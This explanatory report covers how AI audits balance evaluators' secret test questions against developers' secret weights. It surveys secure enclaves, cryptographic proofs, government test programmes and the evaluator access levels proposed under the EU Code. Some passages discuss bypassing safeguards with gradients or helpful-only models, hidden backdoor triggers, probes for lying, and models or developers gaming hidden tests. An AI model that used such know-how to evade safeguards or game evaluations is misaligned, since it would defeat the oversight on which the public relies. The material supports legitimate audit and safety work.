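# Regulator-controlled tests and company-held secrets in AI audits

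## The two secrets in an AI audit

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone other than the developer, the company that built and owns it. The evaluator, who runs the test, may be a regulator, a government institute or an independent auditor. One evaluator may want to know whether a hiring model treats men and women alike, another whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. In many audits, the evaluator's central step is to give the model a set of questions or tasks and score the answers. The questions, the scoring method and the pass mark together make up the test suite.

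Each party has a secret to protect at this step. The evaluator wants to keep its questions from the developer, because a developer that has them can train the model on them, and the score then means little. The developer wants to keep the model from the evaluator and from rivals, because anyone who copies the model has the product. But the test requires running the questions through the model. If the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's own interface, the developer can read them. If the developer hands over the model, the evaluator has a copy that an employee could leak or an intruder could steal.

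Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a Google DeepMind trial of a way to avoid this choice, which they said high-stakes external testing had historically required. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the trial, goes further in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, claiming that every earlier AI evaluation left one side carrying the risk. That is about right for models that developers keep private, but some developers publish their models for anyone to download. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*, an evaluator can run those models on its own machines without showing its questions to anyone.

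### Weights, questions and the score

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous quantity of text until the model's output is useful. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, including the number, type and width of the model's layers of computation. Someone with the weights, the architecture and the code to run them can use the model without asking the developer.

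An ordinary customer has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but nothing more. They usually do this through an application programming interface (API), a channel over which one computer sends requests to another. White-box access covers the model's weights, its architecture and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and at the developer's discretion.

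Machine-learning researchers have long trained a model on one part of their data and tested it on the rest, so that the score measures what the model has learned in general, not what it has memorised. A held-out test set is a set of questions that the evaluator keeps from developers for this reason. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model can solve 60 of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to another 20, it scores 80, and the evaluator can't tell from the score which 20 points came from memory. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, also count transformed versions of test material as contamination, as when the test asks a question in Hindi and the English original was in the training data. Since developers train on a large part of the internet, any published test is at risk. Test maintainers commonly publish one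 portion for developers to experiment with and restrict access to another, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

Rajore and colleagues also write the score as a formula, which shows why the two secrets conflict. M is the architecture, w the weights, x_1 to x_t the questions and l_1 to l_t the correct answers. Let z_i be 1 if M(w, x_i) = l_i, meaning the model answers question i correctly, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is then (z_1 + … + z_t) / t. Any machine that computes M(w, x_i) needs both the developer's secret, w, and the evaluator's secret, x_i. It doesn't need the correct answers, because the evaluator can do the comparison on its own machine. A test through an API therefore reveals the questions but not the answer key or the scoring method, although a developer with the questions can often work out the answers.

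### What the developer protects

The first secret is the model's weights, which hold the results of everything that went into training. In a study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked irretrievably.

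Theft of the weights would also harm the public. Many safeguards, such as limits on what a model will write, are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtains the weights could remove those safeguards and pass the model on. An evaluator that asks for the weights for safety reasons therefore also takes on a safety risk.

Architecture and training methods are harder to guard because they are small enough for an engineer to memorize. They are also valuable. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms, including better architecture, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The paper also lists the training data, the workings of the safeguards and the exact version of the model on sale among the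 things developers hide. Developers have mixed motives for this secrecy. Training data cost money to assemble and may contain users' private posts, which data protection law can forbid the developer to share. But secrecy about the data also shields a developer from copyright claims, and secrecy about versions lets it show the evaluator one model and sell another. A regulator has good reason to protect users' privacy, but no reason to let a developer conceal that it has switched models.

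Black-box access keeps a model's weights with the company, but even the model's answers are valuable to a rival, who can train a cheaper model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a warning about it. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that people have used API access to recover training data and infer characteristics of the underlying model.

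### What the evaluator protects

An evaluator's first concern is keeping its questions usable. Good questions take expertise and money to write, and a set loses most of its value once it leaks into training. Developers can promise, by contract if necessary, not to log what the evaluator sends. Trask and colleagues argue that this may fail even when both parties are honest, because questions can accidentally pass from a developer's systems into a later round of training. Bucknall and colleagues observe that it is also unclear whether an evaluator could check that the promise was kept. To limit this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private one away from the company's API.

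A private test can be contaminated even if nobody leaks its questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private genomics test built from published case reports, which the model was probably trained on even if the questions are new.

Evaluators hide the scoring method because a developer that knows it can raise the score without improving the model. For example, an evaluator might test a classifier, a model that sorts cases into "yes" and "no", only on its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. A developer who knows this can make the classifier flag everything, so that it scores 100% but is useless. Bucknall and colleagues, who also use this measure as an illustration, cite Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the US emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. These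 inputs precisely tracked the official test procedure. Language models can also contain scoring rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a music exercise, it recited four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

Questions that test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon may contain expert knowledge of how to do so. A leak of such questions does harm even if no model trains on them, so the evaluator has to keep them from the public as well as the developer.

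### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues gave this standoff a name and a definition. Let M be the model's owner, here the developer, and E the evaluator. I_M is the set of everything the developer knows or holds, and I_E is the same for the evaluator. Each has a private set, P_M or P_E, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a set of things that it requires from the other for the audit: R_E is what the evaluator requires from the developer, and R_M is what the developer requires from the evaluator. In symbols:

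- The developer's secrets are at stake if P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, meaning that the evaluator requires something the developer wants to hide.
- The evaluator's secrets are at stake if P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, meaning that the developer requires something the evaluator wants to hide.
- There is a mutual privacy problem if both intersections contain something.

The paper swaps the two parties when it describes P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ as the case in which the model owner wants to know something that the evaluator would keep private. R_E is by definition part of what the developer knows, so its overlap with P_M can contain only the developer's secrets. The error does not affect the definition of the mutual problem, because that definition needs both intersections.

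Two cases show how the definition works. In the first, an evaluator wants to search a developer's training images for illegal pictures, using a method it has published. P_M and R_E both contain the images and P_E is empty, so the only conflict is over the developer's secret. In the second, a developer has published its weights. A regulator tests the model on its own machines with 500 secret questions and fails it, and the developer demands to see the questions the model got wrong. P_E and R_M both contain those questions and P_M is empty, so the only conflict is over the regulator's secret.

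In the third case, the model is proprietary and the secret questions concern hacking. The regulator asks for the weights to run the test in its own building. The developer refuses and offers its API instead, provided it can log every request and confirm that the regulator's staff stay within the agreed limits. The weights are in both P_M and R_E. The questions are in P_E, and they are also in R_M because the log would contain them. Neither request is unreasonable, but together they create the mutual problem.

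The developer in that last case wants to know that the evaluator is behaving, and watching is the easiest way to find out. It has no particular wish to read the questions. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a type of information, and an assurance can sometimes replace the secret information. If the developer will accept reliable evidence that the regulator's staff kept to the limits, R_M no longer contains the questions, and if the regulator will accept correct answers from a model it knows is the one on sale, R_E no longer contains the weights. An arbitrary identification number for each model version could likewise establish which model the evaluator tested without revealing how the model works. Most of the technical remedies reduce what each side has to demand in this way, and leave both sides' secrets as they are.

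Where no remedy is in place, the side with more bargaining power keeps its secret. Most external evaluations have relied on voluntary agreements, which a developer can reject if it dislikes the terms, so evaluators have usually sent their questions to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and put the security of the model's weights at risk.

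### Five ways to own the test

People discussing who should "own" an AI test tend to treat five separate jobs as one: setting the standard (what counts as a failure and how much failure is too much), writing the questions, holding them between tests, running them on the model, and judging the answers against the standard.

One body can do nearly all of this. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, provides the data, measures and scoring in its new AI testing programme, and runs volunteers' models in its own environment. In the trial with Google DeepMind, several organisations shared the work. Working groups at MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, defined the hazards and what counted as a violation. Outside suppliers wrote the questions under non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons held them in a reserve that no model had ever processed. The test ran on a machine in Google's cloud, and staff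 of AVERI, an independent auditing institute, judged the answers.

The separation matters because secrecy is essential to only some of these jobs. A regulator can publish its standard in full and keep its questions secret, much as a learner driver knows the traffic rules but not the route of the driving test. It can also have specialists write the questions. But it cannot sensibly let the developer hold the questions or judge the answers, because the developer could train on the questions or pass itself whatever they were. Running the test is the awkward job because it requires bringing the weights and the questions together.

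### Four arrangements

There are four basic ways to bring the two secrets together. They differ in who sees what and in whom or what the parties must trust.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions go to the developer, usually through its API | The questions and the model's answers | The answers | The developer, to keep and reuse nothing and to run the right model |
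| The model goes to the evaluator | Whatever results the evaluator releases | The weights, the architecture and the answers | The evaluator, to guard its copy and to score correctly |
| Both go to a neutral sealed machine | The result, if the parties agree on that | The result, and the answers if the parties agree on that | The maker of the chip and the operator of the machine, not to collude, and the software inside |
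| The developer proves the result cryptographically | The questions, in the usual designs | The result and a proof | The mathematics, and the developer's discretion about the questions |

The sealed machine is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts the contents of its memory so that even the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read them. Of the four arrangements, it is the most direct attempt at a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. An older version of the idea uses a trusted organisation instead of the machine. Both sides give the organisation their secrets, and it runs the test and reports the score. Bucknall and colleagues think this may be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and the arrangement would depend on the intermediary's honesty.

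A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. The developer can use one to convince a regulator that a score came from a particular set of weights without showing the weights. It protects the questions much less well. Both zero-knowledge proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the developer can see the whole audit. Rajore and colleagues tested another cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages to work out the score jointly. This hides both the questions and the weights, but both sides have to know the architecture, and it runs far more slowly than an ordinary test.

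## Programmes in which developers submit systems to a government-held test

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. In the current test, developers send in working programs, NIST runs them on photographs that the developers never see, and anyone can read the scores. Of the four arrangements, only this one has developers send their model to the evaluator. NIST has begun to use this arrangement for other kinds of AI model, and a medical collection with US government funding offers something similar for diagnostic software. All of these tests are voluntary, whereas in China regulators test public chatbots as part of a compulsory filing.

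### Face recognition software

One of NIST's face tests covers identification, such as when police search a gallery of known people for a match to a photograph of an unknown person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the images NIST used in 2018. The main set held 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people. NIST also used 3.2 million webcam pictures, 200,000 side views and 2.5 million news and amateur photographs. Developers had no access to any of these images except the news and amateur photographs, which came from the internet. They may have trained on some of those, but they did not know which ones NIST had chosen.

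The developer sends NIST a compiled library, meaning machine code without the human-readable source code, together with the trained model and any other data files the program needs. It first runs the library on some sample images and includes the output, so that NIST can confirm that the program behaves identically on its own machines. Then it encrypts and signs the package. The test plan by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2017), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test FRVT 2018*, sets out what happens next:

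1. NIST's software passes each gallery photograph to the library, which turns it into a template, a compact description of the face in the developer's own format.
2. NIST joins the templates into one large database, which the library may index to speed up searching.
3. NIST's software passes the library a new photograph, and the library returns a ranked list of the most similar people in the gallery, with a score for each.
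4. NIST checks the list against its own record of who is in the photograph.

The developer's code handles the secret photographs, so NIST has to stop it from taking any data away. The code may not exchange data with any other machine or program. With a few exceptions, it must also give the same output for the same input regardless of what it has processed before, which prevents it from learning during the test. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST will stop all of an organisation's tests and delete its test reports if it catches the organisation's program trying to reach a server.

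Developers are protected mainly by NIST's promises. In its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the agency agrees to guard submissions as it guards its own confidential information, not to share them without written permission, and to use them only for the test. Compiling a program hides how it works, but NIST still holds a copy that runs, and a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program from its machine code. Developers also agree to let NIST publish their results under their names. They can withdraw without being mentioned in the final report only before NIST receives the program, so they can't wait to see their score before deciding.

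The 2018 tests covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. In a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in just over 0.1% of searches. In a smaller gallery of 640,000, one of Microsoft's algorithms left the right person out of its top 50 in 58 of 154,549 searches. Grother and colleagues examined the remaining misses and found that faults in the test had caused some of them, such as wrong identity labels and pictures of objects instead of faces. Outsiders can't find such faults in a secret test, so whoever holds it has to look for them.

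NIST also limits how many programs each developer can submit. In 2018 the limit was three in the first phase and two in each of the next two. NIST later moved to continuous testing, with one entry per developer every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit saves computing and slows down developers who would tune their programs to the test data, since every score reveals a little about the hidden images. Despite the limit, 105 developers had entered 369 identification algorithms by September 2022, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, and 296 developers had entered 814 algorithms in a companion test of whether two photographs show the same person.

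Companies volunteer partly for the publicity. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells identification systems, advertised that it had come first in searches of NIST's gallery of 12 million people. But a company may submit a program that it doesn't sell. NIST therefore publishes the developer's version label, and has published digital fingerprints of the submitted libraries, so that a buyer can ask for the program that NIST tested.

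### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same method more widely. Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers give NIST a model. NIST runs the models on the tasks and publishes the scores under each model's name. A laboratory with unpublished data can learn how well leading models handle it without releasing the data or building a test system.

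According to NIST's *FAQs*, a developer can submit any model that works with the programme's API and meets its evaluation criteria. NIST protects models and datasets as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive but unclassified material. It tests models in the order they arrive. The programme's road map does not limit repeat entries, although developers could use them to tune a model to the hidden questions, as they could with the face tests.

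The programme began with three tasks. In each, the model receives images and text and answers in text. The table takes task sizes from NIST's *AITE Overview* and scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Trials | Measure | Example model's score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Whether a chart of electrical measurements shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
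| Human genome variants | Whether every genetic variant in a list is correct, given an image of that stretch of the genome | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety events | Whether three frames from a video show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted combination of two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The two error rates are false alarms and misses. A model that answered "yes" to every genome question would have a false alarm rate of 1 and a miss rate of 0, for an average of 0.5. Flipping a coin would give the same average, and the example model did slightly worse.

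It was also the only model with published results in August 2026, and because it is open source, nobody had to trust NIST with a secret. NIST has shown that it can run the tests, but not yet that companies will hand over valuable proprietary models. It hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests, but will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models in the first phase.

### Medical images

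The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) began in August 2020 as a collaboration between three American societies of radiologists and medical physicists. The University of Chicago hosts it with federal funding. Hospitals and clinics send it scans without the patients' names. It publishes about 80% of the scans for developers to train on and keeps about 20% for testing.

A secret test set is a poor test if its patients differ by chance from the public ones, because the score then reflects the patients as well as the software. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) explains how the centre splits each new batch of scans. The centre first puts new scans of patients already in the collection with their old ones, so that a developer cannot train on one X-ray of a patient and be tested on another. It then sorts the remaining patients into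 groups with the same clinical site, type of scan, COVID status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity, and randomly sends about a fifth of each group to the secret part. In simulations with 5,000 patients, this method balanced the two parts better than a simple random draw, except for characteristics that very few patients had.

MIDRC (2023) reported that the secret part held about 20,000 imaging studies in January 2023, when it had published about 105,000. Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* reports that the centre had received 567,397 studies in total by February 2025 and released 189,997 of them. To have a program tested on the secret part, a developer submits the finished version for a particular clinical task and patient group. MIDRC runs it on suitable cases in an isolated computing environment and produces a report for the developer and for the Food and Drug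 Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 competition in which MIDRC asked for software that could rate the severity of COVID in a chest X-ray from 0 to 24. The test cases came from scans that MIDRC had not yet published, separate from those it sets aside for FDA use. Participants trained their programs on 2,079 public X-rays and submitted the programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. In June the organisers ran the programs on 197 hidden X-rays and posted the scores. In July they accepted at most three final programs from each participant, ran them on 814 different X-rays and released no scores until the end. Participants could therefore tune their programs to the 197 cases but not to the 814 that decided the ranking.

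Nine algorithms reached the final test. The organisers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best algorithm scored 0.885 against the reference answers, while the radiologists who supplied those answers scored 0.68 to 0.74 against one another. The algorithm could score higher than the radiologists because each reference answer was the median of three radiologists' ratings, which evens out individual differences. A high score therefore means agreement with the combined ratings of radiologists who often disagreed with one another. The competition protected only one of the two secrets to the end, because participants had to publish their algorithms to collect prize money.

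### What a pass proves

Suppose a regulator asks a model 1,000 secret questions and the model breaks the rules on none of them. Let p be the share of all questions of this kind on which the model would break the rules. If the regulator's questions are independent random draws from all such questions, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 37% when p is 0.1%, so the regulator can't rule that rate out. It falls to 5% when p is 0.3%.

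By convention, statisticians reject rates that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound. For n questions without a violation, it is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.299%. At a violation rate just below that, a service that received ten million such requests a day would produce almost 30,000 violations daily.

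To bound a model's violation rate at 0.1%, a regulator needs about 3,000 answers with no violations. But a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half of what the regulator tolerates, has a 78% chance of breaking the rules at least once in 3,000 questions and failing. The regulator can fail fewer good models by asking more questions and allowing a few violations, but it then has to write more questions and keep them secret.

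The independence of the questions matters as much as their number. If the regulator wrote 100 questions and reworded each of them ten ways, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the test effectively contains 100 questions. The upper bound is then about 3%, ten times higher than it would be with 1,000 independent questions.

The bound also holds only for questions like those in the test. Microsoft's face recognition program missed 0.06% of searches in the gallery of 12 million when the gallery held all of each person's earlier photographs and a match anywhere in the top 50 counted. It missed 0.52% of the same searches, almost nine times as many, when the gallery held only each person's latest photograph and only the top candidate counted. NIST warns against expecting AITE scores to carry over to new data and tasks. If a regulator tests a chatbot only with plainly worded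 requests for dangerous information and it refuses them all, the result doesn't limit how often it might answer disguised requests.

### Why these tests are easier than tests of frontier models

The face recognition programs that NIST tested in 2018 ran on ordinary processors without graphics chips, and NIST could copy them to as many machines as it liked. Frontier language models, the most capable of their day, typically need many specialised chips working together and software that the developer has adapted to those chips. An evaluator that wants to run one in its own building needs the chips, the software and people who can operate both.

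A face recognition library also does a single job, so NIST can specify every function in advance and forbid everything else. Language models accept any text, and many now work as agents that browse websites or write and run code over many steps. NIST's ban on outside communication would disable much of what such an agent does. An evaluator has to either build a convincing imitation of the internet or connect the agent to the real one and risk leaking the test questions.

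Scoring is simpler too when each photograph has a name attached. Experts have to judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone make a weapon. NIST met a mild form of this difficulty in a pilot that covered seven AI applications from five organisations, in scenarios such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers. The pilot, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), relied on people to annotate the dialogues and on questionnaires that the testers filled in. When the test is secret, every additional person who reads the dialogues could leak it.

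The biggest difference between these tests and tests of frontier models is how much the developer could lose. Under its agreement with NIST, a face recognition company gives up any claim against the US government over the test. It can accept that risk for a prototype that competes with dozens of others and that it may replace within months. A frontier developer would be handing over its weights, whose theft would do it far more harm and could also endanger the public. It is unlikely to consider a promise of reasonable care sufficient, so proposals for testing frontier models rely on secure enclaves and cryptography for stronger protection.

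## How much access a test needs and what it exposes

Enclaves and cryptography take money and effort, and how much protection a test needs depends on what the evaluator has to see. An evaluator can learn how a chatbot treats ordinary customers by questioning it as a customer would. To find out whether the model has dangerous skills that its safeguards hide, the evaluator has to get past the safeguards, and the deeper its access, the more of the developer's secrets it learns.

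### What an evaluator can learn at each level

The lowest level of access is to the product already on sale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a public product's filters can hide what the model is capable of, and that limits on the number of requests can keep the sample too small. Customers also already have access to any dangerous capability the evaluator finds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that usually tests leading models before release, may have been limited to this level of access in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

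Black-box access before release lets a regulator act in time. It is good at showing what a model can do, because *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves beyond doubt that the model can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, its safety training may keep it from using the skill, or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way.

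Testing a version of the model without safeguards helps to separate the first two explanations. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. For a test, they can switch off the classifiers and supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. If the public version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen and the helpful-only version gets the explanation wrong, the refusal probably isn't hiding much ability. If the helpful-only version gets it right, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, and the regulator knows to test those next. The model's written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers, can also show whether it failed or declined. Charnock and colleagues still count all this as black-box access, because the evaluator only sends and reads text.

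The next rung up is token probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. Suppose a model would pick the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.999^100 is about 0.90. With the probabilities, it can read off the 0.001 after asking once. For a longer answer made up of tokens y_1 to y_k, the evaluator multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it:

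P(answer) = P(y_1 | question) × P(y_2 | question, y_1) × … × P(y_k | question, y_1, …, y_(k−1))

This is the probability of one exact wording. A dangerous explanation could be worded in thousands of ways, so the method works best for short, fixed answers.

Access to probabilities also lets an evaluator measure the average score more precisely with the same number of secret questions. Let p_i be the chance that the model answers question i correctly. If the evaluator draws n questions at random and asks each one once, the variance of the average score is (V + W) / n. V is the variance of p_i across questions, and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance due to chance in individual answers. Reading p_i directly removes W. If the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, V is 0.09 and W is 0.15. On a test of 400 questions, reading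 p_i then reduces the standard error from 2.4 percentage points to 1.5. To get the same precision by asking each question once, the evaluator would have to write almost 670 more questions and keep them secret. It could also remove most of W by asking each question many times, but that takes longer.

Even a helpful-only model may do badly at a task because nobody has trained it to answer in the form the test requires. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, can bring out knowledge the model already has. If an evaluator trains the model on 50 worked problems and it then solves quite different problems in the same field, most of the knowledge was probably there before the fine-tuning. The evaluator can also use fine-tuning to measure how easily someone could train the safeguards away, which matters most when the developer sells fine-tuning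 to its customers. But if the developer hosts the model, it receives the training examples and can guess from them what the test is about.

Some faults are almost impossible to find from outside. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion sequences to try, and trying 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can use gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, to work towards an input that defeats the safeguards instead of guessing. It can also train a probe on the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for internal patterns associated with behaviour such as lying. If it finds nothing, that is evidence of honesty that questioning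 the model can't supply, though it isn't proof.

The evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the weights for any of this. The developer can keep them on its servers and send activations and gradients through an API, or it can invite the evaluator to its offices. But a copy would let the evaluator hide its questions from the developer, which it can't do through an API, and repeat the test a year later on the same unchanged model.

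Evaluators can answer other questions if they know how the developer built the model. A model's behaviour can hint that it has seen private medical records, instructions for making a weapon or the test questions themselves, but evaluators can use the training data to confirm or rule this out. Other records help them interpret their own results. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This gave METR a useful check and let OpenAI keep its test reports private, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

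### Why black-box audits fall short

The argument for deeper access goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that evaluators choose test inputs that reflect their own biases, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Explanations based on outputs alone can also misidentify the cause of a model's behaviour. They therefore wanted auditors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents and data about how the developer built and tested the system. They expected developers to object that this would invite theft, and proposed technical, legal and physical protections, including the API arrangement described above.

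There is a strong case that white-box methods find more than ordinary prompts do, and later experiments have supported it. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered a model's internals and uncovered harmful capabilities that ordinary prompts had missed. Most of this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so it was still unknown how much more they would find in the leading commercial models.

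A black-box test can understate what attackers could do, even if, as a developer could argue, most of them also have only black-box access. Attackers collectively have far more time and people than an evaluator with a week to finish, and a thief who stole the weights would have white-box access. A black-box test may still be enough to justify delaying a release, because a single dangerous answer can do that. To declare a model safe, however, the regulator has to rule out the innocent-looking explanations for the model's failures, and black-box access leaves too many of them open.

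### Three levels of access and the EU Code

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It names three standards that a developer might meet: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) for each standard. Every level includes the access that the levels below it provide.

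| | AL1: best practice | AL2 adds: state of the art | AL3 adds: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box queries, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal that the evaluator defines, full access to the classifiers |
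| Training data | Topics included and excluded, areas covered by fine-tuning | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
| The system on sale | The model's standing instructions, tools and permissions | Settings for tools and for generating text | The design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| The developer's own tests | Basic statements about the results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
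| Safeguards | A list, with their design and performance | Nothing | Classifier thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues based the mapping on the Code's text and on what developers have already done. They include pre-release black-box access in AL1 because it is common practice. They add the helpful-only version and the raw reasoning because the Code requires developers to give evaluators the least restricted version of a model, with its reasoning, for monitoring after release, and they see little extra risk in doing the same before release. Most of what AL2 adds has a precedent at some company. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their classifiers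 to attack. AL3 covers methods that no outside evaluator had yet used on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this is one reading of the Code, and a developer that reaches AL1 may still fall short of what the Code requires. This reading also gives companies influence over their own obligations, because the Code defines best practice as what developers generally accept. If they all offer evaluators less access, the standard falls. The European Commission's power to demand access for itself under the AI Act does not depend on company practice in the same way.

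The gap between recommended and actual access is largest for time. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run its existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong. Longer access causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release a different version from the one tested. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline by giving precise results from fewer answers. Documents can't replace access to the model's internals if the evaluator is looking for a backdoor.

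Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. But somebody has to judge how capable a model is before choosing the access that would reveal it. If the developer makes that judgement, a model that looks weak in the developer's own tests gets the shallowest outside test. AL2 would be a safer default because it also covers the cases where a first impression is most likely to be wrong, and Charnock and colleagues think developers can provide it today.

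### What access costs the developer

The worst outcome for a developer is having its weights copied, but evaluators can leak valuable secrets even without access to the weights. A model calculates its token probabilities from a shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough detailed outputs can work out the length of that list, which reveals part of the architecture. Researchers have done this to a commercial model. With activations and gradients, an outsider could reconstruct more, possibly including some of the weights.

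An evaluator that tests safeguards learns where they fail, and its notes would help anyone trying to bypass them. A dishonest employee could also use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. An evaluator's knowledge and access make it worth attacking. A thief who obtains its passwords can use whatever access it has been granted, which may include models from several developers.

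The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on these risks with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, and on three online workshops between October and December 2025. It rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps substantially, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. The table shows some of the ratings, with a dash where the paper gives none.

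| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
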